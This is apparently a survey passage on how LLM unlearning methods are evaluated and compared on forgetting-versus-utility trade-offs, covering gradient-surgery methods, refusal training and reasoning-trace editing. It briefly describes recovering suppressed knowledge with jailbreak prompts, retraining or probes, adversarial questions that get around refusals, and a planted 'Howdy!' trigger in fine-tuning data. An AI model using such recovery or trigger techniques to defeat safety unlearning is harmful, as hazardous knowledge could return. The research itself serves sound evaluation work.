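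In practice, two unlearned models seldom retain exactly the same amount. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, adjust them afterwards by mixing each unlearned model's parameters with the original's:

$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_u .$$

Evaluators can weigh forgetting against retained abilities by mixing the original model with each unlearned model, where $\alpha=0$ gives the original and $\alpha=1$ the fully unlearned one. They choose the largest $\alpha$ at which the mixture keeps a set share of the original's score on retained data, then compare how much the mixtures have forgotten.

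One approach uses extraction strength to measure both forgetting and retention. The score is higher when a model needs to see less of an answer to complete the rest word for word. A model that needs the first three tokens of a ten-token answer scores about 0.7.

Mixing can completely change how effective a method appears. When Llama-2-7B was trained to forget 5% of the TOFU authors, gradient ascent removed nearly everything, including the answers it was meant to retain. After mixing restored most of those answers, the model's score on the forget set was 0.70, close to the 0.77 it had before unlearning, while NPO's was 0.11. Most of gradient ascent's apparent forgetting therefore depended on severe damage to the whole model. With 1% of the authors to forget, however, gradient ascent did better than NPO, scoring 0.13 against NPO's 0.25.

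The retention levels were only roughly equal. In the 5% experiment, the gradient ascent mixture kept 94% of the original model's score on retained data and the NPO mixture kept 87%, so part of the gap in forgetting may arise because the gradient ascent mixture had to retain more. A mixture is also a different model from the one a gentler training run would have produced. Wang and colleagues defend mixing by arguing that retention is too sensitive to training settings to reach a chosen level reliably by adjusting them.

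Unlearning methods may rank differently at different levels of retained utility. *GRU* (2025) therefore reports forget quality at targets of 85%, 90% and 95% of the original model's utility.

### The choice of axis can reverse the ranking

All these measures start from a given set of scores, but the choice of test can change which models are on the front. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* allows a direct comparison because its Harry Potter experiment with Gemma 4 31B tested the same models on both MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. In this table, the forgetting score is the average weakening of the facts that supported the target, and each front is calculated from only the six models shown.

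| Method | Facts unlearned | Forgetting | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard | On the MMLU front? | On the BIG-Bench Hard front? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Targets only | 55.2% | 74.8% | 74.0% | No | Yes |
| Gradient ascent | Minimum cut | 69.0% | 75.6% | 69.8% | Yes | No |
| Gradient ascent | All support | 100% | 73.8% | 0% | Yes | Yes |
| Gradient difference | All support | 20.8% | 75.4% | 10.6% | No | No |
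| SimNPO | Minimum cut | 68.7% | 74.6% | 73.8% | No | Yes |
| SimNPO | All support | 80.9% | 73.0% | 70.6% | No | Yes |

When retained ability is measured by MMLU, gradient ascent dominates both SimNPO models. If BIG-Bench Hard is used instead, both SimNPO models are on the Pareto front, and one dominates a gradient ascent model that was on the MMLU front. The model that lost all its reasoning is the only one on both fronts.

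Some of these reversals rest on tiny differences. The MMLU scores are all multiples of 0.2%, which suggests a sample of 500 questions, so a gap of 0.8 points would be four questions. But the gap between 0% and 70.6% on BIG-Bench Hard is far too large to be due to chance.

Programming results show a similar effect. In the experiments on outdated Python functions, gradient ascent beat PROD on both forgetting and average pass@1 on HumanEval. But PROD changed fewer of the function calls in unrelated code, so if that measure replaces pass@1, neither method is better on both measures.

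Although their study is about reasoning, Li and colleagues compare R-MUSE with other methods by plotting forget-set accuracy against retain-set accuracy, without a measure of reasoning. Such a plot would hardly show the damage that R²MU did to written reasoning in their experiments.

Tests of retained abilities should also cover knowledge close to what was forgotten. Shkabrii and colleagues invented 1,024 people, each with an occupation and a university subject, and had a model forget the occupations of 256 of them. RMU reduced the model's accuracy on those 256 people's university subjects from 99% to 19%. With their own method, PINT, which makes a model's internal state uninformative about the next token of the forgotten text, accuracy stayed at 97%. A test of general knowledge would have missed this difference, because RMU damaged the model's knowledge of other facts about the same people.

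The choice of forgetting score matters just as much. On a benchmark of BBC news articles, Shkabrii and colleagues tested whether models still knew the reported facts and whether they could still reproduce the articles word for word. On the factual test, models lost at least a third of their utility under every method before they forgot as much as a retrained model. On the copying test, they reached that point with 91% of their utility left under PINT, 83% under gradient ascent and 68% under RMU. A publisher worried about copying and a person who wants a fact removed would draw opposite conclusions about whether unlearning works.

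### Why adding measures settles less

Each added measure makes it less likely that one model dominates another, which limits how much measuring everything can help. Suppose B and C are also tested on programming, and C scores 0.50 to B's 0.45. B then no longer dominates C, and all five invented models are on the Pareto front.

If models' scores are random and unrelated, the chance that one given model dominates another is $1/2^d$ for $d$ measures, so it halves with every measure added. Among 20 such models, an average of 3.6 are on the Pareto front with two measures, 7.3 with three and 11.0 with four. Real scores tend to rise and fall together, which slows this growth, but a claim that a method is "Pareto optimal" on six measures may still mean very little.

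Researchers can keep the extra tests without making each one an axis of the front. They could set minimum scores for general knowledge, mathematics and programming, discard the models that fall short, and compare the rest on forgetting and the ability that matters most. They need to set the minimums before they know the results, or they could choose them to favour one method.

### Common faults in published comparisons

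Many studies report only one setting per method, but the choice of setting can determine whether a method appears to change little or to destroy retained abilities. Gradient difference barely changed Phi-1.5's retained answers with a retain weight of 0.9 but wiped them out with 0.1. Shkabrii and colleagues cite the benchmark project OpenUnlearning for the finding that the rule for picking a model can change which method looks best. They ran about 2,400 settings, which took roughly 2,000 hours on Nvidia H100 processors, so few academic groups could do the same for every study.

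Tuning can also favour one side of the trade-off. In an early version of the PROD paper, Jiang and colleagues describe choosing each method's learning rate by forget quality alone. That rule favours high rates, which do more damage. It will disadvantage a method with no natural stopping point, such as gradient ascent, more than PROD, whose training moves towards a fixed target. The number of settings tried also matters, because an extra one can enlarge a hypervolume but never shrink it.

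On TOFU, some methods train on the same retained answers that are used to calculate the utility score. This is why NPO and another method scored above the original model in Shkabrii and colleagues' experiments. The researchers counted any score above the original's as 100%, which limits but doesn't remove the advantage, since the extra training can also hide damage. Testing on questions that no method trained on would be safer.

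Small test sets make the front uncertain. E is on the front only because its reasoning score is three points higher than B's. On a test the size of HumanEval, that is five problems out of 164, and a slightly different set of problems could put E behind B. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) shows how to report this uncertainty. It repeatedly resamples the test questions and recalculates the difference between each unlearned model and the original on the same questions. For gradient ascent with a KL penalty on Llama-3.1-8B, the change on retained questions was +0.3 points, with a 95% interval from 0.0 to 0.6, so there was no sign of harm, but forgetting was only 2.0 points.

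Resampling questions doesn't capture the variation between training runs. Most of Shkabrii and colleagues' fronts are each drawn from one random seed, so some of the points on them may be due to luck. Picking the best of many runs makes this worse. If 20 equally good models had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of two points, the best would score, on average, almost four points above their true level. Researchers can correct for this by choosing settings on one set of questions and reporting scores on another.

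The choice of what to forget can affect the result even more than the random seed. In Hwang and Lim's experiments on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, gradient ascent had an average hypervolume of 66.3, but it scored 92.8 when it had to forget one of the ten digits and 4.6 when it had to forget another.

Finally, a model can score as having forgotten knowledge that is only suppressed. Wang and colleagues tested how reliable several scores remained when they tried to recover the knowledge with jailbreak prompts, brief retraining or a probe of the model's inner layers. Extraction strength was the most reliable, and ROUGE, which many studies use, was among the least. They judged each score by whether its values before and after an attack were correlated across many models. A score could pass even if every model regained much of the target knowledge, as long as the models stayed in roughly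 the same order. A score that passes is therefore better for comparing how much models forgot than for judging whether any of them forgot enough.

Recovery of forgotten material could change which models are on the front. If brief retraining cut A's forgetting score from 0.90 to 0.60 and left B's at 0.80, B would dominate A, and A would drop out of the comparison even though it had seemed to forget the most.

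### What a comparison should report

A reader can judge a claimed trade-off only if the study reports:

- **All the models, with the search behind them:** the scores of every setting tried, how many settings each method had and how the researchers chose among them.
- **Reference scores:** the original model on every test, the level of guessing, and a retrained model wherever one is affordable.
- **A demanding test of retained ability:** multi-step problems or pass@1, shown separately from general knowledge and using questions that no method trained on.
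- **Forgetting after an attempt at recovery:** the score after brief retraining or probing as well as the score straight after unlearning.
- **Uncertainty:** the number of test questions and the spread between training runs and between targets.
- **The minimum acceptable ability:** a level fixed in advance, below which no amount of forgetting would make the model worth using.

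## Which methods improve the trade-off?

Several newer methods make models forget roughly as much as older ones do, with less damage to the abilities the methods' developers measured. The clearest gains come from keeping the forgetting steps from raising the loss on text the model should retain. But most of the evidence is scores on MMLU and questions about facts. Very little of it covers multi-step reasoning, and none covers code.

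### Giving both gradients equal weight

Let $g_f$ be the gradient of the forget loss and $g_r$ the gradient of the retain loss. With equal weights, gradient difference moves the parameters along $-(g_f + g_r)$, so the longer gradient dominates. As training goes on, that tends to be $g_f$, because gradient ascent pushes harder as the answers to be forgotten become less likely.

NGDiff, a method from Bu and colleagues, divides each gradient by its length before adding them:

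$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta_t\left(\frac{g_r}{\|g_r\|}+\frac{g_f}{\|g_f\|}\right).$$

If $\phi$ is the angle between the two gradients, the dot product of the bracket with $g_r$ is $\|g_r\|(1+\cos\phi)$, and its dot product with $g_f$ is $\|g_f\|(1+\cos\phi)$. Neither can be negative, so a small enough step lowers both losses unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions.

NGDiff also chooses the step size $\eta_t$ automatically. Every ten steps, it calculates the retain loss at the current parameters, one step forward along the update, and one step back. It then fits a parabola through the three values and uses the step size at which the parabola is lowest.

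When used to make Llama-2-7B forget 10% of the TOFU authors, NGDiff and equal-weight gradient difference both removed nearly all the target answers. On retained questions, the word-overlap score was 0.72 with NGDiff and 0.32 with gradient difference. NGDiff worked even better on Mistral-7B, which scored 0.01 on the forgotten questions and nearly 1.00 on the retained ones. The smaller Falcon-1B scored 0.43 on retained questions.

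NGDiff almost stopped Llama-2-7B from copying the text of BBC news articles, but the model retained much of the knowledge in them. Its score on questions about the articles fell from 0.76 to 0.46.

The automatic step size accounts for only part of NGDiff's advantage. On Phi-1.5, it raised NGDiff's score on retained questions from 0.61 to 0.75. Adding it to gradient difference with a retain weight of 0.9 made the model forget far more, but lowered its score on retained questions from 0.99 to 0.42.

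### Resolving conflicts between gradients

PCGrad, an older technique for training one model on several tasks, acts only when the two gradients conflict. It removes the part of the forgetting gradient that points against the retain gradient, then adds the retain gradient:

$$d=g_r+g_f-\frac{g_f\cdot g_r}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r .$$

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem*, apply this separately to each module of the network. They also propose a stricter rule, SAGO, which decides parameter by parameter. With equal weights, the update for parameter $i$ is

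$$d_i=\begin{cases} g_{f,i} & \text{if } g_{f,i}\,g_{r,i}\ge 0\\ g_{r,i} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For each parameter, SAGO uses the forgetting gradient if it has the same sign as the retain gradient, and the retain gradient otherwise.

The researchers had Zephyr-7B-beta, an open 7-billion-parameter model, unlearn hazardous biology, with Wikipedia text as the retain set. Each cell in the table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, where lower is better, followed by accuracy on MMLU. The original model scored 64.4% on the WMDP questions and 59.8% on MMLU.

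| Forget loss | Simple sum | PCGrad | SAGO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 24.7% / 25.1% | 24.5% / 53.0% | 26.0% / 54.1% |
| NPO | 30.5% / 38.2% | 32.9% / 55.4% | 30.0% / 56.0% |
| SimNPO | 26.1% / 26.7% | 28.7% / 56.4% | 28.2% / 57.4% |

Most of the improvement comes from resolving the gradient conflict at all, since SAGO scores only about one point higher than PCGrad, which also resolves it. The simple sums are also weak baselines, because two of them reduced the model to chance level on MMLU. RMU, a fairer comparison, scored 28.0% on the biology questions and 50.1% on MMLU. Its MMLU score was about seven points lower than that of SAGO with SimNPO.

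SAGO's lead over PCGrad was larger when Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained to forget 50 famous people. With NPO as the forget loss, SAGO's word-overlap score on facts about related people was 41.7, compared with 28.4 for PCGrad and 13.1 for the simple sum. Even with SAGO, the score was about half the original model's 85.1.

The best recent methods score almost the same on MMLU. In Xiao and colleagues' biology test, SAGO with gradient ascent scored 54.1%, and BLUR, which prioritizes forgetting, scored 53.5%. *SAUL* (2026) compares a newer method with BLUR on Zephyr-7B-beta at nearly equal forgetting and reports 54.2% for the newer method and 54.0% for BLUR, a difference well within the margin of error. In the same comparison, a method designed to resist relearning scored 41.4%, which suggests that making forgetting more durable can remove considerably more general knowledge.

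### Allowing a small loss at each step

A developer might accept a slight loss of ability in exchange for more forgetting. EUPMU, from Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Utility-Preserving Machine Unlearning with Implicit Gradient Surgery*, therefore sets a tolerance $\varepsilon$ for each step. (This is not the Zhou group that studied ordinary words in TOFU answers.) It looks for the update $d$ that solves

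$$\max_d\; g_f\cdot d-\tfrac12\|d\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad g_r\cdot d\ge-\varepsilon .$$

The first term rewards forgetting, the second keeps the step from growing without limit, and the constraint caps how fast the retain loss may rise. The solution is

$$d=g_f+\lambda g_r,\qquad \lambda=\max\left(0,\;\frac{-g_f\cdot g_r-\varepsilon}{\|g_r\|^2}\right).$$

If the conflict is within the tolerance, $\lambda$ is zero and the step uses only the forget gradient. Otherwise, EUPMU adds just enough of the retain gradient to bring the conflict within the tolerance.

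Calculating the two gradients separately would roughly double the cost of training. EUPMU avoids this by estimating $\lambda$ from the change in the retain loss $\ell_r$ after each step:

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t-\beta\left(\frac{\ell_r(\theta_t)-\ell_r(\theta_{t+1})}{\alpha}+\varepsilon\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\beta$ sets how quickly $\lambda$ adjusts. If the retain loss rises faster than the tolerance allows, $\lambda$ increases, so the next step protects retained data more.

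An image classifier unlearned with EUPMU had a test accuracy of 94.3%, compared with 91.0% for a fixed weighted sum and 94.7% for a retrained model. Training took about two-thirds as long as with separate gradients. The main experiments used image models, so these results don't show how well EUPMU would protect a language model. The small losses EUPMU allows can also add up over many steps.

A two-parameter model shows how the update rules differ when the aim is to lower both losses. Let $g_f=(3,-6)$ and $g_r=(1,2)$, so the gradients agree on the first parameter and conflict on the second. The table gives the approximate change in each loss for a very small step, in multiples of the step size.

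| Rule | Update $d$ | Change in retain loss | Change in forget loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sum | (4, −4) | +4 | −36 |
| NGDiff | (0.9, 0) | −0.9 | −2.7 |
| PCGrad | (5.8, −0.4) | −5 | −19.8 |
| SAGO | (3, 2) | −7 | +3 |
| EUPMU, $\varepsilon=0$ | (4.8, −2.4) | 0 | −28.8 |
| EUPMU, $\varepsilon=4$ | (4, −4) | +4 | −36 |

SAGO protects the retained data best here, but its step partly reverses the forgetting. Its rule guarantees only that a small step won't raise the retain loss. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, its updates still favoured forgetting on average, though less than PCGrad's did.

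Xiao and colleagues also claim to prove that SAGO follows the retain gradient more closely than PCGrad does. That can't hold in every case, because when the two gradients agree on every parameter, SAGO leaves out the retain gradient entirely, while PCGrad includes it. In their experiments, SAGO was closer on average, with a cosine similarity of 0.57 compared with 0.52 for PCGrad.

### Setting a budget for the whole run

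Entesari, Hatami and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Entropic Unlearning*, limit the retain loss itself instead of its change at each step. The developer allows it to exceed the original model's loss by a chosen fraction $a$:

$$\min_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)\le\varepsilon=(1+a)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta_0).$$

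After an initial phase with a fixed $\lambda$, training alternates between two updates:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\left(\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}+\lambda\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}\right),\qquad \lambda\leftarrow\max\left(0,\;\lambda+\eta_\lambda(\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}-\varepsilon)\right).$$

While the retain loss is over budget, $\lambda$ grows. Once the loss falls below budget, $\lambda$ shrinks and can reach zero, so training doesn't waste effort on retained text that the model already predicts well.

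The forget loss pushes the model towards having no preference among the possible next tokens. If $z_{t,k}$ is the logit of token $k$ at position $t$, then for an answer of $T$ tokens and a vocabulary of $V$,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\max_k z_{t,k}-\frac1V\sum_{k=1}^{V}z_{t,k}\right)^2 .$$

With three tokens and logits of 5, 1 and 0, the highest logit is 3 above the average, so the loss is 9. The loss is zero only when all the logits are equal. With a vocabulary of 128,000, if the highest logit is 5 above the average, no token can have a probability above about 0.1%.

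A retrained model would not behave like this, because it would still write fluent English about an author missing from its training data. On TOFU, Llama-3.1-8B had a forgetting score of 0.96 after this method, compared with 0.69 for the retrained model. A judge model rated the unlearned model's fluency at 7.7 out of 10 and the retrained model's at 9.8. Entesari and colleagues attribute the lower fluency to incoherent replies about the forgotten authors.

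TOFU's utility score rose from 0.63 to 0.73, perhaps because of the extra training on retained answers, but the judge's rating for retained knowledge fell from 9.6 to 9.3.

The budget gave less protection on BBC news. Llama 2 7B's word-overlap score on retained questions fell from 0.56 to 0.40, the lowest of the five methods compared. Either training failed to keep the loss within budget, or an average loss within budget still allowed many wrong answers. With Llama 2 13B, gradient difference retained more than the new method and also forgot very slightly more. The mathematical guarantee behind the two updates assumes convex losses, but a neural network's losses are not convex.

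### Choosing better examples

All these methods start from a given forget set and retain set, but a developer may have only one unwanted output and an enormous body of training text. In *Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) propose a way to search that text for both sets.

A choice of examples is called a data Pareto improvement if it lets the same unlearning method forget more without a disproportionate loss of retained ability, or retain more without forgetting less. The first condition is looser than Pareto dominance because it permits some loss of retained ability.

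The search compares gradients. If $q$ is the gradient of the loss on the unwanted output and $g_x$ the gradient on training example $x$, their similarity is

$$\rho(x)=\frac{q\cdot g_x}{\|q\|\,\|g_x\|}.$$

Examples with the highest similarity go into the forget set, and those with the most negative similarity go into the retain set. Training on an example whose gradient points against $q$ makes the unwanted output less likely, so the forgetting and retaining steps now both reduce its probability.

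A full gradient has as many numbers as the model has parameters. The method, called RASLIK, therefore compresses each gradient into a sketch of $k$ numbers by taking its dot products with $k$ random vectors of +1s and −1s, then rescaling the result to length 1. The dot product of two sketches approximates $\rho$, with an error variance on the order of $1/k$. Reversing the signs of the sketch for $q$ gives the query for the retain set with almost no extra computation.

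In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-2.8B on ordinary instructions mixed with 5,000 examples in which the word "Howdy!" triggered a science-fiction reply, then tried to remove the science fiction. In a second experiment, they targeted a set of facts about a virtual world. Across two models, two targets and two unlearning methods, they made eight comparisons of RASLIK with random selection, keyword search, text similarity and an "oracle" that was given the correct labels.

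RASLIK was on the Pareto front in all eight comparisons, but random selection was also on it in five. RASLIK dominated the oracle only once, when OLMo was trained to forget the science fiction with a KL penalty. In that comparison, RASLIK's word-overlap score was 0.246 on the target and 0.572 on other instructions, compared with the oracle's 0.248 and 0.525. The claim that RASLIK consistently beats the oracle depends mostly on a measure of distance from perfect forgetting and retention.

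RASLIK's selection of the retain set could also be a weakness, because it chooses examples that oppose the unwanted output rather than examples that represent what the model's users need. Such a set might contain no mathematics or code.

### Training a model to refuse

*RULE* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to teach a model which questions to refuse. If the unlearning target is Stephen King, the model first trains on refusals to a small number of questions about him, so that it sometimes refuses and reinforcement learning can reward those refusals. An OpenAI model then rewrites the questions with a different name, such as J.K. Rowling, to produce similar questions that the model being trained should still answer.

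Each reply earns half a point for each condition it meets:

- **Questions about the target:** the reply matches a list of refusal phrases, and it names the target.
- **Rewritten questions:** the reply is not a refusal, and it overlaps enough with the original model's answer.

Both stages matter. The model hardly forgot anything without the initial training on refusals. Removing the rewritten questions made it refuse far too often, and its score on facts it should have kept fell to 23.6.

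The table shows word-overlap scores for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Lower scores are better in every column except the last. The adversarial questions are written to get around a refusal. The three RULE rows use different reinforcement learning algorithms.

| Method | Target, all questions | Target, direct questions | Target, adversarial questions | Related facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.9 | 70.3 | 74.7 | 87.6 |
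| SimNPO | 40.1 | 36.1 | 42.2 | 76.5 |
| SimNPO with retain loss | 47.0 | 39.2 | 50.7 | 79.5 |
| RULE, PPO | 27.4 | 15.3 | 36.0 | 73.9 |
| RULE, GRPO | 27.7 | 16.8 | 38.3 | 73.7 |
| RULE, Reinforce++ | 22.6 | 12.6 | 35.0 | 64.2 |

RULE revealed the least about the target, and it used only about 12% of the forget data and 8% of the retain data. But all three versions of RULE kept fewer related facts than any of the nine baselines, so none beat a baseline on both measures. Six baselines are also on the Pareto front, meaning that no other method beat them on both measures. The GRPO version of RULE isn't on the front, because the PPO version did very slightly better on both.

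Zhang and colleagues base their claim of "Pareto optimality" partly on the area under each method's front, calculated for minimum retention levels from 0.4 to 0.7. RULE had the largest area at every level. With a minimum of 0.75, all nine baselines in their main results would qualify, but none of the three RULE models would. Their front contains only the methods and settings they tried, so it can't show that no better trade-off exists.

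The reward depends only on the wording of a reply, so it doesn't directly train the model to lose the underlying knowledge. With GRPO, the model scored more than twice as high on adversarial questions about the target as on direct ones. This suggests that refusals hid some knowledge the model still had, though the two sets of questions may also differ in difficulty.

RULE's developers tested general reasoning. The score rose from 41.0 to 41.7 with GRPO, and even gradient ascent lowered it only to 40.4. The unlearning in this experiment was evidently too mild for either method to damage reasoning much, so we can infer little about whether RULE would protect it under stronger unlearning.

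### Stopping a leak while the model reasons

The method in *REDaCT* leaves the parameters unchanged and edits the reasoning trace as the model works. A small classifier checks each sentence for information the model is supposed to have forgotten. When it finds the first leak, the software cuts the trace just before the leaking sentence and inserts a learned vector, called a corrective embedding, into the model's input. The model then continues from there, and the software repeats the check until it finds no leak or reaches a limit on attempts.

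To learn the vector, the developers collect traces that leak and cut each one at the same point. They train the vector to make a refusal more likely and the original leaking text less likely:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{refusal}}+\max(0,\;m_f-\mathcal{L}_{\text{leak}})+\max(0,\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}-m_r).$$

Each loss on the right measures how unlikely one continuation is. The second term has no effect once the leaking text is unlikely enough to reach the threshold $m_f$. The third term keeps ordinary reasoning text from becoming more unlikely than the limit $m_r$.

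*REDaCT* reports perfect forgetting in final answers, nearly perfect forgetting in reasoning traces, and none of the collapse it found with R²MU. The questions in its benchmark, R-TOFU, are about invented authors, so coherent traces on it are not evidence that a model can still solve hard problems.

If the classifier never flags a sentence, the model answers exactly as it did before, so any damage to mathematics or programming would have to come from false alarms. These could matter most in long traces. If the classifier wrongly flags each harmless sentence with probability $f$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one interruption in $N$ sentences is

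$$1-(1-f)^N .$$

A classifier with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per sentence would interrupt about 1% of ten-sentence traces but 39% of 500-sentence traces. A useful test would measure accuracy on long mathematics problems with the classifier switched on and off.

As with R-MUSE, the forgotten facts stay in the parameters, so the method suits only models that a company runs on its own servers.

### What the developers tested

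The table covers the main experiments for each method.

| Method | What it had to forget | Tests of retained ability | Multi-step reasoning or code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NGDiff | Invented authors, news | Questions about other authors and articles | Neither |
| SAGO | Hazardous knowledge, famous people | MMLU, facts about related people | Neither |
| EUPMU | Image classes, characters and styles | Image classification and image quality | Neither |
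| Constrained entropic unlearning | Invented authors, news | TOFU utility, questions about other articles | Neither |
| RASLIK | Triggered science fiction, a virtual world | Word overlap on ordinary instructions | Neither |
| RULE | Famous people, books, news | Facts about related people, general tests | Reasoning, but not code |
| REDaCT | Invented authors | Facts about authors, coherence of traces | Coherence of traces only |

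The gradient methods may protect reasoning less well than they protect MMLU scores, because their guarantees apply only to the retain loss. In SAGO's biology experiment, that loss covered only Wikipedia text.

Developers could add worked mathematics and working programs to the retain set, then compare SAGO or NGDiff with a simple weighted sum on the same data. Adding worked solutions to R²MU's training data restored most of the mathematical ability the model had lost, so the choice of retain data could matter more than the rule for combining gradients.
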